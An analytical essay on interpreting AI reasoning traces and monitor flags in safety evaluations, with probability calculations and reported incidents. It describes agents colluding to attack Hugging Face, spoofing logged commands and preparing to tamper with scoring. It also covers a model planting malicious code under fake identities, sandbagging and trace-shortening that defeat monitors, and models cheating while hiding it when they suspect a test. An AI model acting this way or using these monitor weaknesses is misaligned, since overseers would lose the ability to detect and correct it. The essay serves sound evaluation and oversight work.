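A monitor doesn't need the reasoning trace to catch many severe kinds of misbehavior, since OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are incriminating enough by themselves. The reasoning matters more when an honest mistake would look the same as a deliberate act. OpenAI's example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, for instance in a safety evaluation. Suppose a sandbagging model fails a certain question 90% of the time and an honest model fails it 45% of the time. A failure then only doubles the odds of sandbagging. If the model also wrote that it should get the question wrong, inability becomes a very unlikely explanation.

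The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 contains a small example. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent ran a command that should have printed REAL, but the output was SPOOFTEST. A reader who saw only the log could take this for a malfunction, but the agent noted with excitement in its reasoning that the spoof had worked. It was testing a way to run one command while appearing to run another.

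A written plan is better evidence of what a model is doing than of why it is doing it. In hint tests, models often gave reasons other than the ones that led to their answers, and a misbehaving model can do the same. If a model writes that it will switch off a log to save disk space and then switches it off, the plan and the action match, but saving space may not be the real reason.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

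Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 runs. A monitor that detects 80% of misbehaving runs and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 8 of the 10 and about 100 of the other 99,990. Only 8 of the 108 flagged runs, or about 7%, would contain misbehavior, even though the monitor is 800 times as likely to flag a misbehaving run as any other run (a likelihood ratio of 800).

A second check can rescue the result. If it favors real cases over false alarms by 100 to 1, the odds go from 8:100 to 800:100, which is a probability of about 89%. For example, a check that keeps all 8 real flags and one in 100 of the false alarms leaves nine flags, eight of them real. The more common the misbehavior, the less the check has to do:

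| Misbehaving runs per 100,000 | Real flags | False alarms | Real share of flags | Real share after a 100-to-1 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 44% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 99 | 89% | 99.9% |

The second check helps this much only if it doesn't repeat the monitor's mistakes. Another AI model that reads the same ambiguous sentence may misread it in the same way. If it confirms half of the false alarms, 8 of the remaining 58 flags are real, and the probability rises only from 7% to 14%. A good check uses evidence the monitor didn't have, such as the files the tested model changed or the results of running that model again.

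The number of unchecked flags is also a poor guide to whether a model misbehaves at all. A model that never misbehaved would still produce about 100 false alarms in 100,000 runs, and chance would often move that number by 10 in either direction, so a total of 108 would not be unusual. After the 100-to-1 check, a model that misbehaves would have about nine flags and one that never does would have about one, a difference that is much easier to detect.

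OpenAI's experience with its severity scale fits this arithmetic. The top level of the scale, which runs from 0 to 4, is for an action that seems to belong to a broader misaligned plan. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the only alerts at that level had been false alarms and synthetic tests of the monitor. Real cases may be extremely rare, or the monitor may miss them, and the alerts alone can't show which. Staff who see such an alert should investigate at once because so much could be at stake, but they shouldn't assume it is real before they have investigated.

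### What weakens a flag

A model may describe a harmful act in its trace and then decide against it. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test set for monitors, gives an example in which a user asked a model how to hide mace from airport security. The model went through ways of concealing the spray in its trace but refused to help in its answer. A monitor that flags this trace is correct that it describes a harmful act, but whether the model did any harm depends on whether the user could read the trace.

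An agent's reason for holding back also matters. METR found one agent that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it, which counts in that agent's favor. Another refused on ethical grounds to reboot or delete the company's machines but kept using credentials it had obtained illegitimately, so a flag on its run would be correct. Agent 49903 prepared to tamper with the scoring of its task, then removed its script minutes before submitting. It had estimated that tampering was more likely to make it fail than to help, so its trace gives no reason to expect the same restraint when the odds are better.

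Ambiguous wording is another source of error, especially in the clipped style of raw traces. The agents in the Hugging Face incident called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen an answer obtained by cheating, because they thought this would disqualify it. A reader who didn't know the term could easily take it for sabotage. METR's investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some large project until their third visit to OpenAI, when they learned it was an agent's name. In their published excerpts, they marked phrases whose meaning they were still unsure of.

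Monitors also make mistakes, and they seem to judge traces less accurately than other text. Wu and colleagues collected 5,000 cases, each with a prompt, a trace and a final answer, and used them to test 18 guardrail models, which are small AI models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The average F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 75.8% for prompts, 70.5% for answers and 66.3% for traces.

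YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the most balanced guardrail model on traces, missed 13.65% of the unsafe traces and flagged 15.77% of the safe ones, so its flags have a likelihood ratio of only about 5.5. In the test set, where 46% of the traces are unsafe, about 82% of its flags would be correct. If one trace in 10,000 were unsafe, only about one flag in 1,800 would be correct.

Some of the guardrail models also explain their verdicts, but their explanations overlapped little with the passages the annotators had marked as evidence. The best overlap score for traces was 14.9%. The score counts shared words, so different phrasing may explain part of the gap, but an evaluator still can't assume that a monitor's explanation identifies the right passage.

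Three larger AI models supplied most of the test's reference labels by majority vote, so a guardrail model could lose points for disagreeing with a mistaken label. The test also covers harmful content, such as smuggling advice, rather than plans to deceive a developer. The guardrail models tested have at most 20 billion parameters, while OpenAI uses full reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 Thinking to read traces. The error rates therefore don't apply to a leading developer's monitor, and an evaluator would have to ask the developer for that monitor's rates.

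### GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks

A flag also means less if the model misbehaved only because it thought its environment wasn't real. OpenAI notes that careless behavior in a test can result from mistaking the setting for a toy environment. UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published with the model, show how hard it is to tell from a trace whether this is why a model misbehaved.

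These tests concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Other AI models simulated all the tool responses, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. Astra acted maliciously in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Among other things, it wrote malicious code as a contribution to an open-source project, created fake identities to deceive the developers, and made legitimate contributions first to win their trust. UK AISI found that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

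The traces rule out one innocent explanation, that Astra never considered whether it was allowed to do this. In a group of runs more likely to bring out the behavior, it thought about the limits of its task every time. It tried to ask the user's permission for some actions 81% of the time. But 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of these cases it had written that the messages were automated. An agent that recognizes a reply as automated and carries on has not mistaken it for consent, though its actions would look the same if it had.

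The explicit ban cut the rate thirtyfold. This suggests that Astra often took instructions that didn't mention the internet as permission to use it, and that it was not determined to attack regardless of its instructions. The rate under the ban is uncertain, because two cases in 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

The role of the simulation is harder to establish. Astra often considered that its environment might be fake and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it, but UK AISI says it is unclear how much this influenced its actions. The tests are weaker evidence if Astra attacks only targets that it has correctly recognised as simulated. But the same sentences could come from a model that attacks whenever it can persuade itself that the target is fake, or from one that would attack anyway and mentions the simulation in passing. UK AISI has reason to worry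 about these possibilities because, in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

### What the traces settled in two real incidents

UK AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026, during routine tests of hacking ability. In 10 of 122 runs, it identified 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This time the agents had access to the real internet. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the institute had granted this access deliberately and had switched off the model developers' cyber safeguards, and he found the attacks entirely unsurprising.

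UK AISI published some of the reasoning. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes one trace in which the agent concluded that the software platform GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but seems to have decided that the developers it was dealing with there were part of the test. The trace makes it hard to claim that the agent thought everything was simulated, but it doesn't establish that the agent knew it was deceiving real people. UK AISI said at the time that its analysis of what the agent believed gave "a mixed picture", according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

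In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. Rereading the trace can't settle whether a model attacked because it believed the target was fictional. A more direct test would be to replay the scenario and tell the model that the target is real. If the attack rate fell, the belief probably mattered. If it didn't, either something else caused the attack or the model didn't believe the correction.

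A convenient belief in a trace also deserves suspicion. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* found that models sometimes suggest they are in a simulation without good evidence. Anthropic reviewed separate incidents in cybersecurity tests of its models and named biased reasoning as one of two recurring alignment problems.

METR had much more text to work with in the Hugging Face case, where three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. Their most useful finding was probably about motive. METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed interest in how the scoring program worked or in gaining access to it. This was the main motive for about 60% of them, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. Someone who saw only the break-in might assume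 instead that the agents wanted to steal answers.

This motive would have been hard to guess without the traces, because it rested on a mistake. The agents already knew how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check. The traces were still reliable evidence of what the agents believed about the scoring.

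The reasoning also shows that agents often understood that their behavior was unintended. One wrote that the user had authorized only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task, but it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question.

The transcripts were so long that METR left most of the reading to AI models, and it did not have time to check in detail how those models had classified the agents' motives. The agents often wrote about helping their "peers", and one researcher noted that they had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why they followed one another's requests, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behavior had arisen, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The public has less evidence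 than METR had, because OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. METR paraphrased others.

### How to confirm a flag

The first step is to read the whole run, which shows whether the model acted on the bad idea in its trace and where that idea came from. Korbak and colleagues mention a model that wrote that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. That trace reveals a real problem, but obeying an attacker's text calls for a different remedy from a scheme of the model's own. They also note that traces can reveal faults in the test, such as software bugs. In ExploitGym, an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into by the required method, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

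When runs are too long for people to read in full, someone should at least read the passages the conclusion depends on. METR describes an agent that used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocuous description. The AI model that summarised the run did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI model then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. An evaluator who relied on these summaries could have dismissed a correct flag. UK AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators check their interpretation of a run against the transcript.

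Next, the evaluator compares the text with the actions. A plan the model carried out is much more serious than one it dropped, and a reassuring statement doesn't prove that the model did nothing wrong. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models that had access to simulated business tools and scored 17,420 runs. The models sometimes refused a request in their final message after attempting the forbidden action. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told them to check that each action was authorised. The study scored final messages, not traces, but the same comparison works for both.

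The record of actions can also be wrong. METR found clear evidence of spoofed commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning, so in this incident the traces helped expose tampering with the log. When the stakes are high, an evaluator should also check records the model could not change, such as logs kept on another machine.

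The third step is to resample, or run the model again under the same conditions. Starting from the beginning shows how often the model misbehaves at all. Starting just before the flagged passage, with everything up to that point held fixed, shows how often it makes the same choice from there. A few harmless repeats prove little, because a model that misbehaves 5% of the time from that point still has a 36% chance of showing no misbehavior in 20 attempts. Harmless repeats also suggest only that the original misbehavior was unusual, not that it didn't happen.

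Outside investigators can't always do this. METR had no access to the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents.

The fourth step is to vary the scenario, preferably by changing one thing at a time, to find out what the behavior depends on. Apollo Research did this with the simulated research task in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It added an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause and found no false labels in 20,000 runs, according to OpenAI. At the original rate there would have been about 34, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Astra seems to have falsified data only when nobody had explained the consequences.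 A behavior that persisted after such an explanation would be more worrying for a release, because that kind of clarification would not fix it.

Varying the instructions also shows how far a result depends on their wording. Cartagena and Teixeira gave each model neutral instructions, instructions that stressed safety and instructions that encouraged it to use its tools. The share of runs without a forbidden action varied by 21 percentage points in the steadiest model and by 57 in the most sensitive one. If a flag appears under only one set of instructions, the evaluator needs to know whether customers will give the model similar instructions.

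The evaluator can only then decide whether the finding concerns one run or the model. One confirmed case refutes a claim that the model never misbehaves, but estimating how often it misbehaves requires a count of independent runs, and runs in the same incident may not be independent. UK AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. But iTnews reports that in one run, a Mythos 5 agent deliberately left its account credentials in a public place for other agents in the same test to use. That agent's decision could have affected several runs, so 21% may be a poor estimate of how often the model would go out of scope on its own.

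The same caution applies to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they read one another's messages on a message board and hundreds joined after a few made a breakthrough. METR found that about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The incident is good evidence that both models could take part in such an attack. To estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would do so in ordinary use, an evaluator would need separate runs of that model, without the message board and with the safeguards that customers get.

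## Weighing a trace that shows no misbehavior

A clean trace is weak evidence of good behavior if misbehaving runs often leave clean traces too. UK AISI found many such runs in tests where nobody had told the models to misbehave. The tests ask a model to hack into a system within set limits, and AISI counts going outside those limits or breaking an explicit rule as cheating. Every model in the study cheated at least some of the time, as The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports, and the models often did not mention it in their reasoning. In some runs, a model wrote about whether a step would count as cheating and then took it anyway.

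UK AISI could count cases where the reasoning didn't reveal the cheating because its monitor checked the models' actions as well. The monitor would still have missed cheating that showed up in neither, so The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* treats the reported rates as lower bounds. UK AISI also revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which often makes a monitor miss more cases. Questioning the models afterwards was not a reliable substitute, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time and, even when they admitted the action, often presented it as permitted.

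### Short and empty traces

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra help explain why misbehaving runs can look clean. A monitor that could read only the trace did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed as the traces got longer. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have had an advantage with traces in its own style, but OpenAI's review of the individual tests suggests that the gap came mainly from the traces themselves.

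Astra's short traces account for most of the gap. They often omit or weaken the evidence that a monitor needs, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. The difference is especially large at the medium reasoning setting, where Astra writes much less than its predecessor and scores lower on almost every test.

A monitor that reads only the trace will pass an empty one whether or not the model misbehaved. The pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, unless misbehaving runs are more or less likely than harmless ones to have empty traces. Suppose that 40% of runs of each kind have empty traces, and that the monitor catches 80% of the misbehaving runs that do have text, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an evaluator starts with a 10% probability of misbehavior, a clean verdict on a trace with text lowers it to about 2.2%, while an empty trace leaves it at 10%. An evaluator who lumps the two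 together gets about 5.5%, which is too high for traces with text and too low for empty ones, so it is better to count empty traces as unread.

Outside evaluators can face the same problem even when the model wrote out its reasoning, because they sometimes see only a summary of it. During UK AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking runs. The institute warned that this could undermine its own monitoring if it continued after release. When UK AISI read the raw reasoning, it could generally follow it, but Astra wrote in a more compressed style than its predecessors and used more unclear phrases. There was also preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

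To isolate the effect of length, OpenAI compared traces of similar length from the two models. The gap largely closed among longer traces in three tests: ShadeArena, in which a model pursues a hidden side task alongside its main one; a set of impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat; and a set of health questions with missing evidence. For risks like these, an evaluator can get stronger evidence from clean traces by testing at a setting where the model writes more, provided that customers will use that setting too. In two other tests, one on destructive actions and one that OpenAI calls Patient Opinion, Astra's traces remained less revealing even when long.

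### Innocent reasons and mild wording

In the Patient Opinion test, OpenAI adds a patient's opinion to a health question, which shifts the model's answers. Astra's traces then give reasons that seem independent of the opinion. Suppose a model recommends a treatment in 50 of 100 runs without the patient's opinion and in 70 of 100 with it. The opinion accounts for at least 20 of those 70 recommendations, but all 70 traces may contain a respectable medical argument, so even a careful reader can't tell which recommendations the opinion caused. The influence becomes visible only when someone compares the two sets of runs.

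A trace can also describe misbehavior in words that make it look clean. In the impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as normal code modularization (splitting a program into parts). OpenAI thinks this was a minor cause of Astra's lower score on short traces in that test. The larger cause was where the monitor drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. OpenAI says the milder wording is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, in which a model argues its way toward a convenient conclusion, but doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment. A monitor that sees only the reasoning has little to check such a description against. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that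 monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

OpenAI's staff read the misses in one of these tests, which checked whether the model gets consent before acting, and found that most came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader rather than real misses. In some cases, the user had approved the action in a later message that the monitor couldn't see. A measured detection rate can therefore be too low as well as too high, and someone has to read the misses to find out which.

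Astra scored higher than its predecessor when the monitor read only the actions and outputs. In two tests, including Patient Opinion, this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. A reader who had only the trace would have missed those admissions. In ShadeArena, however, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because it hid them more clumsily. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less inclined to hide them, so a successor that hides them more skilfully could score lower. On average, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only actions, so a clean action log doesn't make up for an uninformative trace.

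Astra can also shape its reasoning on request far more than its predecessors could. Release tests rarely ask a model to do this, but OpenAI found that Astra sometimes does it unasked. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted target in its hacking exercises. A monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When the instructions mentioned the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to evade it. Some successful attacks came with no reasoning at all. A monitor that saw everything, not just the trace, still caught all of them.

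But when OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, the monitor did about as well whether or not the model knew that someone would read its reasoning. It did much worse once OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. A trace-only monitor looking specifically for sandbagging then caught under 11% of Astra's cases, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The likelihood ratio of a clean verdict on Astra would be at least 0.89, so even a long series of clean answers might be weak evidence against sandbagging if the model hid it consistently.

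The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of the sandbagging on this test by either model, even when the models had no instructions about hiding it. A clean result from this layer is therefore almost no evidence that a model didn't sandbag on a test of this kind, though it may be good evidence about other behavior. OpenAI concludes that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

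### When a model suspects a test

In the cases so far, the monitor missed misbehavior that occurred. A clean trace can also mislead when the monitor correctly finds no misbehavior, if the model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

This is one reason why Apollo Research drew no conclusion about Astra's alignment from its low rates of misbehavior. At the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be undergoing an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and at the highest setting it did so in 50.6%. (Apollo couldn't make the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to that model's traces.)

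A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken a clean result. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 1% of the runs that it takes to be real and in none of the runs that it recognises as tests, and that the monitor catches everything. An evaluator does 300 runs and finds nothing. The chance of that result depends on how often the model recognises the test:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of 300 clean runs from the misaligned model |
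|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 95% | 86% |

A model that never misbehaves would produce 300 clean runs every time, so these percentages are also the likelihood ratios of the clean result. The result cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of 20 if the model never recognises a test, but barely changes them if it recognises 95% of tests.

Evaluators can count only the times a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, and it may suspect this more often. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* cites a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and infers that later models in the series will always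 recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction is a guess, but the existing rates are already high enough to weaken a clean result.

An evaluator can set aside the runs in which the model wrote about being tested and look at the rest. OpenAI did this with its simulation of past coding tasks, in which Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. In the cases where neither model expressed any, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol. The runs in which Astra openly suspected a test therefore don't explain its lower count, though the count could still reflect suspicion that Astra never wrote down.

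OpenAI therefore also measured how realistic the simulation was. It showed a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the original run and Astra's simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI considers this figure more informative than the rates of stated awareness. But the figure depends on the judge, and Astra might notice things that the judge missed.

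Even when a trace states a suspicion, that doesn't prove the suspicion changed the model's behavior. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the term metagaming for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario. OpenAI's card separates this from oversight gaming, in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. In the hacking exercises with a planted target, much of Astra's metagaming was about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which would not by itself explain why Astra left the target alone. The classification still comes from a monitor reading the trace, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't establish cause.

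*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay, argues that these low rates are not reassuring. Astra gets better results than its predecessor while writing far less, so it may recognise a test without writing about it. The essay also notes that Astra improved most on a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, and less on more realistic office and coding tasks. This pattern would fit training that fixed known failures one by one without changing their cause, though OpenAI says it built no training environments specifically for that test.

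The weak point of the argument is that it takes Astra to be gaming tests if it writes about them often and hiding the fact if it seldom does. An observation can't support a hypothesis that would have predicted the opposite just as well. The essay does establish a more modest point, that a low rate of stated awareness should not reassure anyone much when the model writes so little.

METR raised a related worry after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any other publicly available model it had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behavior was so obvious, since more serious problems would probably have been noticed too. METR added that it could become more concerned if visible misbehavior dropped sharply in future models, because they might have learned to evade detection.

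A clean record raises suspicion in this way only if a deceptive model is more likely than an honest one to produce it. That is possible, because an honest but careless model will be flagged for some of its mistakes, while a careful deceiver will avoid flags. But Astra's record isn't that clean. The model still received serious flags in OpenAI's simulation and attacked outside projects in UK AISI's.

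Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In a November 2026 study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar cases from real coding work. The models wrote that they suspected a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Yet all six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

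The likely explanation is that the models often misunderstood what the test was for. They respected the warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about doing so, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the data, presumably because they mistook the warning for an attacker's text and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the real cases only roughly match the test and that six models are a small sample. The warnings test also mostly covers low-stakes situations, where a model has little to gain from pretending.

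Given the study's results, an evaluator can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behavior will be worse by some fixed amount, since the error can run either way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test could rank models even though it got their rates wrong. But a release decision often needs the rate. UK AISI says that it can't rule out evaluation awareness as a reason for good behavior in its tests of whether models sabotage safety research.

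### When training shapes the trace

If the grader can see the trace, training directly rewards reasoning that looks good to the grader. This can happen by accident, for instance if someone passes the grader a whole transcript instead of only the final answer. A model can then raise its score by no longer writing about misbehavior, without misbehaving any less.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs and its traces reveal 80 of them. After training of this kind, it still misbehaves in 100 runs, but its traces reveal only 20. A developer who counts revealed cases sees a drop of three quarters and may take it for progress. But the likelihood ratio of a clean trace has risen from about 0.2 to about 0.8, so a clean trace is now much weaker evidence of safety.

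OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning. If so, accidental grading is not the main reason why Astra's traces reveal less. But training can also change traces without direct pressure. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* showed this for flawed rewards that depend only on the output. Guan and colleagues followed two earlier OpenAI models through training and found that monitorability held up on average. It fell, however, on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, as their traces got shorter.

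OpenAI doesn't yet know what caused the changes in Astra, but it is quite confident that differences in the model's architecture aren't responsible. The model's control over its own reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, more than it had in earlier models. Its ability to work without written reasoning also grew, but that correlation doesn't show whether one change led to the other or a third factor led to both.

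Until the cause is known, counts of flags from two models are hard to compare. In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the two models had misbehaved equally often and all the flags were correct, the monitor would have caught Astra's misbehavior at only about 47% of the rate at which it caught Sol's. A drop in detection that large seems unlikely, because severe misbehavior often shows in the actions and Astra also did better in tests that score actions directly. But a smaller drop could explain part of the difference. To find out how much, OpenAI would have to measure the monitor's detection rate for both models on tasks of this kind.

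### When the trace misleads the monitor

Giving a monitor more to read can make its clean verdicts less reliable. In the UK AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 1% in both conditions, a clean verdict based on the actions alone would lower a 10% probability of misbehavior to about 2.1%, while one based on the actions and the reasoning would lower it only to about 5.4%. The monitor may also have raised fewer false alarms when it could read the reasoning, which could have made its flags more reliable, but the miss rates don't show whether it did.

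OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't give the number of records, but if the monitor judged the same records both times, there must have been at least 37, because no smaller number gives both 19% and 51% after rounding. With 37 records, the monitor would have missed 7 in one condition and 19 in the other, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The small sample is therefore less of a concern than the possibility that the records are not independent. If they came from a handful of scenarios that UK AISI ran many times, one persuasive line of reasoning could account for most of the extra misses.

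The card doesn't explain the result either. One plausible cause is that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning made the violations sound acceptable and the monitor accepted that reasoning, as Anthropic's monitor probably would have in the incident where Anthropic's model justified its actions in writing. In one of OpenAI's own sabotage tests, Astra similarly presented a prohibited change as a permitted test, and a monitor with access to everything let it pass. The monitor may also have missed the important action in a much longer record. Blind spots shared by the two Astra models could also have contributed. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process raw reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and the institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

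Other results point the opposite way. Exame mentions tests presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in which reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal. In OpenAI's suite, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better on average than those that couldn't. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a monitor that could see everything caught nearly all of Astra's attempts, but OpenAI had designed it for that specific environment and set it to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. A monitor's instructions may matter as much as the material it reads. No single experiment has varied both in a way that would separate their effects.

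An evaluator can use both versions, with one monitor reading only the actions and another reading everything, and count a run as clean only if both pass it. In UK AISI's simulation, this combination would have caught at least 81% of the violations, since the action-only monitor caught that many by itself. If each monitor had a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate would be at most 2%. Runs that the first monitor flags and the second passes deserve human review, because the reasoning may have led the second monitor to miss a real violation.

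### What to check before giving a clean trace any weight

The easiest checks need only the records of the runs. An evaluator should count the traces that are empty, very short or missing, and exclude them from the clean traces used as evidence. The remaining traces should come from the reasoning setting that customers will use. If the evaluator had only summaries, someone with access to both the summaries and the raw traces would have to check how often the summaries leave something out.

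The next question is whether the monitor could have caught the behavior at issue. The best way to find out is to mix in runs from the same model that are known to contain the behavior and count how many the monitor flags. In some of these runs, the model should describe its conduct in mild terms or give a respectable reason for it. Otherwise, a monitor that catches only open confessions will look better than it is. It also helps to know whether the model could have learned that someone would read its reasoning, because a detection rate measured on a model that didn't know may be too high for one that does.

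An evaluator who suspects a hidden influence, such as a user's opinion or the prospect of avoiding restrictions, should run the same tasks with and without it and compare the answers. A difference shows that the influence is real, even if every trace looks clean.

To account for evaluation awareness, the evaluator should report how often the model's traces mention a test, give the results with and without those runs, and compare that rate with the one in real use. A large gap between the two rates, such as the one Hsu and Arnesen found, means the clean results come from conditions the model distinguishes from real use. More realistic tests can narrow the gap. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from real internal transcripts, according to Business Standard, but it also intends to keep using other arguments for safety.

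Only the developer can answer questions about training. A reviewer should ask it what share of training runs showed the reasoning to a grader, which kinds of task those runs covered, and whether the detection rate differs between models trained with and without that exposure. Even a small share could matter if it was concentrated in tasks that gave the model an incentive to cheat.

Finally, the weight of a clean trace depends on how hard anyone looked for misbehavior. Infobae reports that OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures in its models. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. If a search like this finds no misbehavior, that is stronger evidence than the same number of clean traces from routine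 tasks, because a model with these tendencies would have had many more chances to reveal them.

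## When a clean trace counts for more: tasks that need written reasoning

A model can follow a hint or favor a patient's opinion without writing anything down, so its traces often leave these influences out. Planning a long cyberattack without writing anything down is much harder. If a harmful task takes more sequential steps than a model can carry out internally, the model has to write some of them down to succeed, and a trace without them is evidence that it didn't succeed. This is the main reply to people who distrust clean traces, but it applies only to tasks that models can't do internally, and the range they can do internally grew quickly in 2026.

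### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads the text so far and runs it through a fixed stack of layers to produce the next token, a word or part of a word. Each layer does a little computation on the results of the layer below. As Schulz explains, information can move between positions in the text within a layer, but it can't go back from a higher layer to a lower one. A model can therefore take only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. To take more, it has to write the token and read it back in at the bottom of the stack.

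Suppose a model has 100 layers and must do a calculation with 400 steps, where each step needs the previous step's result and takes two layers. The model can do at most 50 steps in one pass through its layers, so it needs at least eight passes, and the chain of results can continue from one pass to the next only through the tokens it writes. If the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal state behind it consists of thousands of numbers. This bottleneck helps a monitor because tokens are far easier to read than those numbers are to interpret.

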